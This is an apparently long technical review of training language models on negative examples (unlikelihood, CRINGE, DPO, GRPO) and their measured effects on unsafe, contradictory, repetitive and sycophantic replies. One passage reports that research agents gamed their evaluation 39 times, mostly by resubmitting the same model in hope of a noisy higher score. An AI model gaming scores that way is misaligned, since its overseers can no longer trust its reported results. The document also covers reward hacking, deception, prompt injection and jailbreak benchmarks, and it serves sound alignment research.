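Direct Preference Optimization also widens the gap between two replies, but it measures how far the gap has moved since the start of training. Its formula comes from a different problem. Suppose a developer had a reward $r(x, y)$ for every reply and wanted the model that earns the most reward without straying too far from a reference model, where $\beta$ sets the price of straying. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the solution:

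$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal model's probability for each reply is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one reply's reward is two points higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 7 when $\beta = 1$ and by nearly half a billion when $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore permits much larger changes from the reference model.

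Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over all possible replies. DPO gets around this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

It then assumes that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the two replies. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the $Z$ terms cancel. Replacing the ideal model with the one being trained, and taking the negative log of this probability, gives the loss:

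$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta D), \qquad D = \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

$D$ is the amount by which the gap between the replies has widened compared with the reference. The original paper, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), stresses that this needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. A training step moves the weights in the direction

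$$\beta\, \sigma(-\beta D)\, \left[\nabla \log p(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log p(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

The bracket combines an ordinary step on the preferred reply with a reversed step on the rejected one, which grows as a token gets rarer. The factor $\sigma(-\beta D)$ scales both steps, where $D$ is how far the log-probability gap between the two replies has widened since the start of training. At the start $D$ is 0, so the factor is one half for every pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.05 once $D$ reaches 30.

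In DPO, the reference model affects only the weight on each pair, so it determines when the push on a pair fades but not its direction. DPO initially gives the same weight to a pair the model gets badly wrong and a pair where the model already strongly favours the good reply. Pairwise CRINGE gives less weight to a pair where the model already strongly favours the good reply.

In the four-token example, "hate" and "love" can stand for complete replies of one token each. The difference between their log-probabilities is then the difference between their logits, so DPO, like CRINGE, moves only those two logits. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first push on each is 0.05. This is much less than CRINGE's 0.62, but a developer can compensate with a higher learning rate. The DPO and CRINGE formulas are the same for one-token replies if $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives both tokens equal probability.

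For longer replies, the similarity ends at the first token where the two replies differ. After that, each reply has its own context and its own probabilities, and training applies a reversed step to each token of the rejected reply, which raises all the alternatives at that position.

Training on a finite set of pairs only loosely limits how far the model strays from the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes this limit as built into the loss, which is true of the ideal solution above. However, the loss depends on only one number per pair, $D$, and never pulls the model back once $D$ is large. The loss can even fall while both replies become less likely, provided the rejected reply's likelihood falls faster, which is the source of likelihood displacement.

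### Negative rewards

Reinforcement learning can do without pairs altogether. The model produces an output, the labeller gives it a reward, and a policy-gradient update makes the output more or less likely in proportion to that reward. In the simplest version, the weights move in the direction

$$r(x,y)\, \sum_t \nabla \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A reward of +1 gives an ordinary training step on the model's own output, and a reward of −1 gives a step in the opposite direction. Every token in a failed output gets the same reward of −1.

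The reversed step has the defect described at the start, but fresh sampling largely fixes it. If the model writes "love" 57% of the time, training pushes it down on 57% of the samples. When the rate has fallen to 1%, training pushes it down on only one sample in a hundred. The average push on the logit is therefore $p(1-p)$, which shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, where they trained models on maths problems using only the models' own wrong answers. They note that once the model consistently avoids a mistake, the updates against it stop by themselves.

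Using the average probability of a failed output's tokens as its loss gives the same factor, $1 - p_{\text{neg}}$, directly. In the four-token example, this factor is 0.43. Multiplying the unlikelihood changes by it lowers "love" by 0.25 and raises "hate" by 0.20, "avoid" by 0.04 and "teaspoon" by 0.006.

The push from a reversed step fades naturally only if the data is on-policy. If a developer stores old failures and keeps applying the reversed step to them, the push no longer weakens when the model stops making the mistake. The CRINGE loop also reuses old failures, but it applies its own loss to them. That loss, like unlikelihood and DPO, is safer on stored data in this respect because it has fading built in.

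Practical algorithms limit updates when the model has changed since it produced the samples. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and GRPO, described earlier, both compute the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. For a failed output, clipping stops the loss from directly lowering a token's probability further once this ratio falls below $1 - \epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, "love" could drop from 57% to about 45% before clipping took effect, and it would then stay clipped until the next round of sampling. Clipping limits how far one batch of samples can directly lower a token's probability, but not the total change over many batches.

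A penalty on the distance from a reference model can pull the model being trained toward that reference. DPO's loss also uses a reference model but has no separate term that does this. GRPO's formula includes such a penalty, but Zhu and colleagues report that developers working on reasoning often make it very small or drop it because the results are better without it.

GRPO computes a relative reward for each output by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four outputs fails, it gets −1.73 and each good output gets +0.58. If three fail, each failure gets −0.58 and the good output gets +1.73. GRPO therefore penalises a rare failure more strongly than a common one when it appears.

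### When most of a bad reply is harmless

The four-token example assumed that the labeller had marked "love" itself as bad, but the label usually applies to the whole reply. If the chatbot writes "I love running", the training penalises all three tokens, even though nothing is wrong with "I" or "running". In a 200-token reply with one contradictory phrase, nearly all the penalised tokens are harmless.

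The losses differ greatly in how much they lower each token's logit. In the following table, the probabilities of "I" and "running" are invented, and their best alternatives have probabilities of 5% and 10% respectively. The other columns show how far a step of size 1 lowers each token's logit. The last column is for a sampled output with a reward of −1, without Zhu and colleagues' extra factor of $p$.

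| Token | Probability | Unlikelihood | CRINGE | Negative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| love | 57% | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| running | 50% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

Unlikelihood and CRINGE push hardest against tokens to which the model gives high probability, and in most replies those are function words, word endings and other necessary parts of the language. A negative reward barely changes their probability. Zhu and colleagues see this as a major strength, because it lets training "penalize mistakes without erasing fundamental knowledge". But a negative reward spares predictable tokens whether or not they are harmless. In the table, it still penalizes "running" more than "love". And if the model gave the contradiction a 99% probability, each sampled failure would barely lower it, whereas unlikelihood would push against it with almost full force.

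Positive examples provide much of the protection that the other losses lack. Suppose that every reply to some prompt starts with "I", and that the data contain equal numbers of good and bad replies. The ordinary loss on each good reply raises the logit of "I" by $1 - p$, and unlikelihood on each bad reply lowers it by $\alpha p$. These balance when

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of "I" would end up at 50%, even though every good reply starts with it. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it would stay at 99%. The result for CRINGE is the same if a single alternative holds the remaining probability. "Love" appears only in the bad replies, so no good example counteracts the penalty on it. A small weight therefore lets good examples keep the shared tokens likely while the faulty ones still become less likely, though more slowly. This may partly explain why Xu and colleagues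 got their best results with weights of 0.005 to 0.01. Adolphs and colleagues tried much larger weights, from 0.5 to 5, in their safety and contradiction experiments, where the mix of data was different.

DPO does not penalise the words that the rejected reply shares with the preferred one before they first differ. If the preferred reply is "I hate running" and the rejected one is "I love running", the probability of "I" is the same in both, so it cancels out when DPO compares them. Training pushes the probability of "hate" up and that of "love" down. It also pushes "running" up after "I hate" and down after "I love", but these effects largely cancel where the two contexts depend on the same weights. DPO therefore targets a fault well when the replies differ only at the fault. If they have nothing in common, it pushes down every word of the rejected reply.

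GRPO has a similar safeguard. The relative rewards in a group add up to zero, so if every output starts with "I" and all are equally long, the pushes on that token cancel. When lengths differ, they cancel only partly, because the formula divides each output's push by its number of tokens. A faulty word in a 200-token output therefore gets a tenth of the push it would get in a 20-token one. To assign blame more precisely, PPO trains a second model to predict the reward and compares each token with that prediction, so tokens in the same output can get different amounts of credit or blame. How well this works depends on how accurate the predictions are.

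The most precise solution is to label tokens rather than replies, which is easy for some faults. Against repetition, Li and colleagues penalise only the tokens that belong to a repeated phrase. Against overused words they scale the penalty for each word:

$$\beta(y_c) = p_{\text{model}}(y_c)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{model}}(y_c)}{p_{\text{human}}(y_c)}$$

Here the two probabilities are the word's overall frequencies in the model's output and in human text. A word that makes up 2% of the model's output and 1% of human text gets a weight of 0.014, and the weight drops to zero once the frequencies match. This suits a common word, which should become less frequent but not disappear. For contradictions, Li and colleagues had labels only for whole sentences, so they penalised every token in a contradictory sentence.

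An experiment by Welleck and colleagues gives some idea of how much it matters which tokens are penalised. They penalised a random 10% of the tokens in text their model had generated, without checking whether those tokens were repetitions. When the model then generated text by choosing the most probable token at each step, the share of repeated four-token phrases fell from 43% to 25%. Penalising only the tokens in repeated phrases brought it down to 13%, while penalising a random 90% of tokens didn't reduce repetition under the same method of generation. The random 10% probably helped because so much of the generated text was repetition that the penalties often fell on repeated tokens by chance. They would be much less likely to fall on a single contradictory word in a long reply.

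## Did the loop reduce unsafe, contradictory and repetitive replies in the first experiments?

In experiments between 2019 and 2023, training on negative examples made unsafe, contradictory and repetitive replies much rarer, at least by the measures the researchers used. Most of the improvement came from the first round of training on labelled examples, and a further round on freshly sampled outputs usually added less. Most of the models had a few hundred million weights, far fewer than today's, and the faults were common enough to count easily.

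### Contradictions

Li and colleagues took their contradictions from Dialogue NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs based on conversations between people playing assigned characters. In each pair, the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Li and colleagues applied the unlikelihood loss to about 110,000 contradicting pairs as negative examples, and used about 310,000 of the other pairs as positive examples.

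The researchers gave the model a line and two possible continuations, one consistent and one contradictory, and counted how often the consistent one had the higher average probability per token. When the consistent continuation followed from the line, the ordinarily trained model gave it the higher probability 72% of the time, and unlikelihood training raised this to 96%. When the consistent continuation was merely neutral, the figure rose from 18% to 78%. Guessing would score 50%, so the 18% fits the researchers' suspicion that contradictions get high probabilities because they reuse so many words from the line.

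Training cut the average probability of a token in a contradictory continuation from 1 in 12.5 to 1 in 249. In ordinary conversation, the average probability of a token in the human reply fell only from 1 in 11.4 to 1 in 11.9. The effect was weaker when the prompt was a whole conversation. The probability of contradictory tokens fell from 1 in 36 to 1 in 64, and the model gave neutral continuations a higher probability than contradictory ones 70% of the time, up from 37%.

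Only the unlikelihood model had trained on the consistent pairs, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Those pairs can't explain much of the change in the sentence-pair test, though, because consistent continuations also became somewhat less likely there. A bigger limitation is that the model didn't write anything in these tests. It got better at ranking sentences from the dataset, but that doesn't prove it contradicted itself less in conversation.

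Adolphs and colleagues trained a 400-million-weight version of BlenderBot on the human-written contradictions that Nie and colleagues had collected. A classifier then checked the replies the chatbot wrote in other conversations from the same dataset. The classifier passed 79.3% of replies after ordinary training, 92.3% after unlikelihood training, and 95.3% after CRINGE training on the human labels alone. One round of the loop raised this to 96.5%, removing about a quarter of the remaining contradictions.

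A chatbot could pass this test by giving the same empty reply to everything. To check for that, Adolphs and colleagues measured F1 on ConvAI2, a dataset of small talk. F1 measures the word overlap between the chatbot's reply and the one a person gave at the same point. If the chatbot writes "I have two dogs" and the person wrote "I have a cat and two dogs", all four of the chatbot's words match (100%), and they cover four of the person's seven (57%). F1 is the harmonic mean of these two shares, here 73%. Real scores are much lower because there are many good ways to reply. The ordinary chatbot scored 18.0%, and CRINGE scored 18.4% both before and after the extra round.

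The extra round lowered F1 somewhat on the validation data, which researchers use to choose settings. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that removing one fault can lower performance on other conversations. They suggest controlling this by adjusting the weight on the CRINGE loss or the number of rounds.

F1 is a weak check, however, because it was measured on different conversations from those in the contradiction test. In one published example from that test, the chatbot plays someone who has just said they can't wait to gamble in Las Vegas. The ordinary chatbot replied that it didn't really gamble much. Both CRINGE versions avoided the contradiction, but mainly by changing the subject. They replied "That's a good way to look at it!" and asked what the other person did in their free time.

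### Unsafe replies

To train against malicious replies, He and Glass wrote a list of 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid". For each sentence, they used a search algorithm to look for prompts after which the model would give it a high probability. Whenever the search succeeded, they trained the model to give that sentence a lower probability after that prompt.

The experiments also included a second list of 500 sentences, kept out of training. For a model trained on film subtitles, the search initially succeeded for 37% of these sentences, and for 12% after training on negative examples. Adding 2,000 paraphrases to the training list lowered this to 6%. But the second list contained close variants of the training sentences, such as "you are so stupid", so the result shows that the training carried over to new wordings but is little evidence about new kinds of malice.

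The training also sometimes made harmless words too unlikely in normal text if they appeared often in the malicious sentences. He and Glass fixed this by exempting seven common tokens from the penalty, including "you", "are" and the marker that ends a reply.

For CRINGE, Adolphs and colleagues used comments from Wikipedia discussions that people had labelled as toxic. The original chatbot had learned from Reddit, where people often answer abuse with abuse, and it tended to do the same. This table shows the percentage of its replies that two automatic tools rated as safe:

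| Training | Classifier used in the loop | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.4% | 77.2% |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% |
| CRINGE, human labels only | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| CRINGE, after one round | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 100.0% |

*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) had proposed a rival method of the same name a few months earlier. The method gives the model a second output layer, which rates every possible next token as good or bad. It combines these ratings with the usual probabilities when the model writes.

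The 99.9% in the first column may be too high, because the classifier that scored the test also labelled the chatbot's replies for training. If it wrongly passed a certain kind of insult, the loop would use that insult as a positive example, and the test would count it as safe. The other figures in that column have a milder version of this problem. Arora and colleagues built the classifier and trained it on the same safety datasets as the chatbots, so it may miss kinds of unsafe reply that those datasets don't cover.

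Perspective API, a toxic-language detector not used in training, confirms the main result, including the benefit of the extra round, which cut unsafe replies from 2.5% to 0.1%. But it doesn't confirm that CRINGE beats DIRECTOR. The two are practically tied on the test prompts, while CRINGE leads 99.6% to 97.7% on the validation prompts. Differences of a couple of points between methods seem to depend on the tool and the prompts.

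Neither tool measures how safe people would find the replies. Adolphs and colleagues report no human ratings, but Arora and colleagues had people rate 150 replies from DIRECTOR and 150 from the ordinary chatbot, on the same kind of prompts. The raters found 71% of DIRECTOR's replies and 36% of the ordinary chatbot's safe, while the classifier had passed 90% and 61%. People were stricter than the classifier but saw a similar gap between the two models. If the same holds for CRINGE, the improvement is real, but the true share of safe replies is probably well below 99.9%.

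Arora and colleagues also tried reranking, using the evaluation classifier itself to choose among the ordinary chatbot's candidate replies. Only 74.6% of the chosen replies passed, so for about a quarter of the prompts the chatbot apparently hadn't produced any passing candidate. Retraining could help with those prompts because it changed which candidates the chatbot produced.

Some of the new replies were safe but bland. Adolphs and colleagues print three of the final CRINGE model's replies to offensive prompts. Two start with "I'm sorry you feel that way", and one of these then asks about pets. Arora and colleagues noticed that DIRECTOR's safe replies could also be more generic and less connected to the prompt, although they thought this might be a good way to respond to abuse.

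Negative examples worked less well in a test based on conversations with real users. In 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, on a public website. About 30% of users' conversations were adversarial or toxic. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) used the conversations to train a version with 3 billion weights. In the most adversarial conversations, 64.2% of the original model's replies were safe. General training on good and bad replies with the CRINGE loss lowered the share to 59.8%. Adding the deployed chatbot's unsafe replies as negative examples only brought it back to 64.8%, and F1 fell from 17.5% to 12.3%.

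One possible reason is that the unsafe replies came from the deployed 175-billion-parameter model, so they were off-policy for the smaller model, which may have failed in different ways. These examples also included no safe replies for it to learn from. When Xu, Ju and colleagues trained the model to respond to unsafe prompts by suggesting another topic, the share of safe replies rose to over 99%. The model then used this response too often, so the researchers added that response as a negative example after harmless prompts. The share of safe replies stayed above 99%, and the model regained most of the conversational quality it had lost.

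The researchers applied what they had learned to the full-size chatbot, and human raters judged 94.4% of the new version's replies to be good, compared with 85.3% for the old one. These ratings are better evidence of overall quality than an automatic score, but they don't isolate the effect of the negative examples.

### Repetition

Li and colleagues had a model answer questions from ELI5, a dataset of long explanations from Reddit, and penalised the phrases it repeated within an answer. The share of duplicate phrases fell from 62% to 5.5%, compared with 1% in human answers. F1 rose from 13.0% to 18.3%, and people preferred the new answers significantly more often than the old ones.

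Reducing one kind of repetition could increase another. In conversations where the chatbot had a passage of facts to draw on, Li and colleagues penalised only phrases copied from the prompt. The share of copied phrases fell from 44% to 23%, but repetition within the reply rose from 1.4% to 3.7%.

People didn't always prefer models whose word statistics were closer to those of human text. In one dataset, the most common words made up 40% of human text and 49% of the original model's. The heaviest penalty brought the model's share down to 40%, but people didn't significantly prefer the result to the original. They did prefer two versions with milder penalties, which still slightly overused common words.

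He and Glass trained against stock replies for 20 passes over their data. For a model trained on telephone conversations, the most common reply fell from 37% of all replies to 12% after this training, close to the 10% in human replies. Human raters picked the new model's reply in 36% of comparisons and the old model's in 18%, with no preference in the rest.

The training also penalized the marker that ends a reply, because every negative example contained it. The model therefore learned to keep writing, and its replies became long and ungrammatical. Removing the marker's penalty entirely made replies extremely short, so He and Glass reduced that penalty to a tenth of its original size.

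Reply length can also distort the results, since shorter replies have fewer chances to repeat anything. Arora and colleagues tested several methods on GPT-2 Medium, whose replies averaged 51 tokens with about 15 repeated three-token phrases. Unlikelihood training on the model's own text reduced the repeats to 1.1, but it also shortened the replies to 30 tokens. To control for length, they made DIRECTOR write 52 tokens every time. Its replies still had only 2.1 repeats, so shorter replies can explain only a small part of its improvement.

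Xu and colleagues used a similar test for pairwise CRINGE, training GPT-2 Medium on the repetition pairs described earlier. The model began with 15.21 repeated three-token phrases per reply, while the human replies had 0.892. The first round of training reduced the model's count to 1.39, and a second brought it close to the human level. DPO also came close to the human level.

The first round of training had therefore already closed more than 96% of the gap. At that stage, the original CRINGE loss reduced repeats further, to 1.18, but it lowered F1 from 11.7% to 11.3%, whereas pairwise CRINGE raised F1 to 12.4%. The extra round improved F1 for both losses. Its main benefit here may have been better text, since little repetition was left to remove.

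### How much did another round add?

Xu and colleagues also ran the loop on general instructions, using AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with 805 test instructions. A language model judge compares each reply with one from Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Their Llama model started at 36.7%, after training on demonstrations alone. Training on human preference pairs, and then on new pairs from the model's own replies, gave these averages over three runs:

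| Loss | After human preference pairs | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Original CRINGE | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise CRINGE | 52.0% | 54.7% |

The human preference pairs added 15.3 points for pairwise CRINGE, and the extra round added 2.7, or about 22 of the 805 comparisons. A gain that small could be partly chance for any one loss, but the extra round improved results for all of them. The reward model that labelled the training replies was separate from the judge, so this result doesn't have the shared-classifier problem of the CRINGE safety test.

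It is less clear why the extra round helped. The round added 20,000 new instructions as well as fresh replies, so some of the gain may have come from training on more varied prompts. To isolate the effect of the fresh replies, Xu and colleagues would have needed to compare them with the older model's replies to the same new instructions.

The extra round helped most in the CRINGE safety test, where it removed nearly all the remaining unsafe replies, compared with about a quarter of the remaining contradictions. The training data may explain part of this difference. The contradiction data already contained full conversations, but most of the safety data that Arora and colleagues used consisted of single comments, so they trained on each comment as both the prompt and the reply. Adolphs and colleagues followed their set-up, and if they prepared the data the same way, the sampled replies would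 have been among the first realistic examples of how the chatbot responded to abuse.

A single extra round can't show whether the gains would continue, level off or reverse. In Adolphs and colleagues' test on open-domain conversation, that round already lowered F1 slightly on topics the model hadn't seen in training.

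## How well does it work on current language models?

Recent experiments have reduced a much wider range of failures than early experiments did, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). But in many of them the model trains mainly on its good outputs, so it is often hard to tell how much the bad outputs contributed.

The broadest set of results comes from a search run by AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic, search for training methods against ten failures. For each failure, five Claude agents worked in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, proposed a method and wrote the code. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30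 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped making progress, and proposed 1,601 methods in all.

The rules banned benchmark data and any training text from Claude or another stronger model. Otherwise the agents could simply have taught the small model to copy Claude.

The score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes on each benchmark:

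$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

Each failure has three to five benchmarks. On each one, the method is scored by how much of the gap between the starting score and 1 it closes, and the overall score is the geometric mean of these results. For example, if one benchmark rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and another from 0.5 to 0.6, the method closes 80% of the first gap and 20% of the second, so its overall score is 40%. If any benchmark does not improve, the overall score is zero.

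The first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives these results for the best method against each failure. The last column shows the most common type of method among all the proposals, which for some failures follows only from the paper's published counts:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model | Gap closed | Most common training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
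| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Preference optimisation |
| Deception | Contradicts its own neutral answer under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% | Supervised, later preference |
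| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape the text | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Preference optimisation |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | Phi-4-mini | 57% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Preference optimisation |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Supervised fine-tuning |
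| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Supervised, later preference |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Self-distillation |

Supervised fine-tuning uses the ordinary loss on chosen outputs. Preference optimisation covers DPO and similar losses, which also need a rejected output. Self-distillation trains the model to match the probabilities of a frozen copy of itself under better conditions, such as without pressure from a user.

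The models are small, with 2 to 7 billion weights, and the researchers picked ones that had a lot of room to improve on the failure in question. The figures are also somewhat too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. The researchers caught agents cheating 39 times. In 26 of those cases, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope that noise would raise its score. None of the reported methods came from these 39 cases.

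### How much of this came from negative examples?

Of the 1,601 proposed methods, 74% trained the model on text it had generated. Most of that text served as examples to imitate, so the figure is not strong support for training on a model's own failures. Preference optimisation was the main technique in 28% of the proposals, and 19% added an unlikelihood term to some other technique, so at most 47% did either.

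The best method against deception used no negative examples. An agent first collected the model's answers to neutral questions, such as the capital of Australia. It then trained the model, using the ordinary loss, to give the same answers when the prompt offered a tip for a pleasing reply or asked it to continue a document containing a false claim. To stop the model from contradicting every document, the agent also included the same document prompts with a true claim in place of the false one.

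The best human proposal for the same failure used the model's bad outputs only to choose prompts. The method was to sample the model under pressure, keep the prompts on which it gave in, and discard the bad answers. The proposal's author had considered training against those answers but decided that preference optimisation on a small set of pairs was too risky, because in published cases it had moved the model in the wrong direction.

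For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues ran three more searches with restrictions on the agents' tools. With only the ordinary loss, the best method closed 6.0% of the gap using public text and 4.5% when the agents could also use the model's own outputs. Also allowing self-distillation raised the figure to 18.7%, compared with 26.4% in the unrestricted search. The agents could not use preference optimisation in any of the three restricted searches, so most of the unrestricted search's improvement was possible without it.

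Self-distillation lowers the probability of bad tokens without anyone having to label them. If a user's false belief makes the word "yes" much more likely than it is in the frozen copy, training pushes "yes" back down. Most of the methods in the unrestricted search also used activation steering to make the frozen copy less sycophantic. Activation steering shifts a model's internal values in a chosen direction while it generates text. Chen and colleagues think the steering explains most of the remaining difference, but they ran each restricted search only once and for only one failure.

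Ordinary training on the model's own good answers closed 82% of the gap for deception, but hardly any of it for sycophancy. The two searches used different models and benchmarks, which may account for part of the difference.

The results for power seeking and reward hacking are better evidence for negative examples. For power seeking, 95% of the proposals used preference optimisation, mostly DPO, and the best closed 41% of the gap. For reward hacking, judging from the published counts, all 44 proposals used it, and the best closed 96%. Preference optimisation trains a model to make rejected outputs less likely relative to preferred ones. However, Chen and colleagues don't count how many rejected outputs were the model's own mistakes. The agents could have built some of them from templates, which 94% of all proposals used somewhere in their data.

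For jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents started mostly with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, after it had scored better. This suggests the rejected outputs helped. But the later methods also built on what the agents had already learned, and a shared leaderboard encouraged the agents to copy the leading method.

The popularity of a method is weak evidence of its quality. In a separate search on power seeking, the researchers accepted only proposals that a language model judged surprising. The best of these matched the usual methods on the benchmarks and produced models that behaved much more safely in open-ended tests. Applying the same rule to sycophancy led to worse behaviour in the open-ended tests, so unusual methods weren't better in general.

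Collecting more examples didn't seem to matter much. The typical training set ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination, and for most failures the better methods didn't use more data than the worse ones. The clear exception was power seeking, where the lowest-scoring tenth of methods used 286 examples on average and the highest-scoring tenth used 530.

### Did the improvements carry over?

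The agents never saw the test questions, but they knew the names of the benchmarks, so the researchers kept another benchmark secret for each failure. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten failures.

They also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and a judge then rates the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the tester and the judge. Ratings run from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, and depend on the worst behaviour in the conversation. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure, whether the conversations had one, three or five turns.

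The improvements varied a lot in size. With three turns, the best method against prompt injection lowered the average rating from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to a perfect 1. The best method against deception lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, even though it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A middling method from the deception leaderboard did just as well in Petri, with 5.4, so the later benchmark gains for deception brought no measurable improvement in new conversations. One of the lowest-ranked methods made the model worse than no training, with a rating of 8.1.

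Using several benchmarks was essential. When the agents could see their score on only one prompt injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second. The CRINGE loop runs the same risk because it relies on a single labeller.

The improvement on the secret benchmark remained when the researchers reran each selected method on a model at least 1.8 times as large. The largest increase in size was 4.7 times, from a Llama model with 3 billion weights to a Phi model with 14 billion, for power seeking. The paper also gives a figure of 4.5 times, which is for deception and the increase from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. In four of the ten cases the larger model came from a different family, which makes the result more convincing. However, none of these models is close to the size of a leading commercial one.

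### What did the improvements cost?

Some capability scores fell in the study's detailed results, although Anthropic says in its summary that Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about things like format, fell for all ten reported methods, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10 points after the training against reward hacking and by 5 after the training against social bias. On general knowledge questions, most of the models did as well as before or better.

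The researchers rejected a method only if its score fell by more than chance would likely explain. The instruction test had 200 questions, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. Each drop on its own could therefore be noise, but it is hard to explain all ten scores falling by chance, even though some of the runs share a starting model.

The later version of the paper is more cautious. Its title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", and its abstract now describes general capability as "largely" preserved. The new title also fits the method better, since the agents can work only on failures that someone already knows how to measure, not on ones that are new or so rare that nobody has built a benchmark for them. The researchers add that their tests are only stand-ins for behaviour in real use, that they checked only three kinds of capability, and that they didn't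 test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.

### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. For each failure, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%. For sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%.

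For deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while human researchers closed 20%. Claude's average is over the winners of several searches, each with many attempts, and the human average is over six single proposals. Claude's best proposal was about 20% better than the best human one. The human researchers also never saw how their methods scored and couldn't revise them, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. It mostly shows how much a method can gain from being tested and adjusted many times.

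### Larger models

In two further experiments, the agents worked on all their targets at once. Twelve agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, and another twelve trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Petri rated ten kinds of harmful behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and help with self-harm. The average rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for GLM and from 6.54 to 4.30 for Qwen. Both models improved on all ten.

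The agents could have lowered the ratings much further by making the models refuse more. The best acceptable version of GLM-4-32B scored 21.6 out of 100 on the combined measure, where higher is better. Another version scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model. Over-refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

The closest test to a leading commercial model used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. This time the agent was Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model. It made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours, and its best dataset closed 65% of the gap in Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That dataset had only about 2,400 examples, but they came from simple templates and public datasets, so the result is weak evidence about training a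 model on its own failures.

### A3

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) automated a similar process in *A3*, but started from a single bad output. Their system, the Automated Alignment Agent (A3), first proposes an explanation of why the prompt led to the failure. It then writes new prompts to test this explanation and variations on it, with 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts for each. The harmless prompts show whether a fix also changes the model's behaviour where nothing was wrong.

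For sycophancy, a harmful prompt is a conversation in which the user rejects a correct answer from the model. In its harmless counterpart, the user rejects an incorrect one. A model that never changed its answer would pass the harmful prompts and fail the harmless ones.

A3 then fine-tunes the model with the ordinary loss, adjusting the mix of data and the training settings across 30 attempts. The failures determine which prompts the training covers, but the loss uses no negative examples. A3 reduced the failure rate of Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct on sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks that combine several tricks in one prompt. On types of sycophancy prompt that A3 kept out of training, the failure rate was 5.3%, against a target of below 5%, and the model was wrongly defensive on 1.1% of the harmless prompts.

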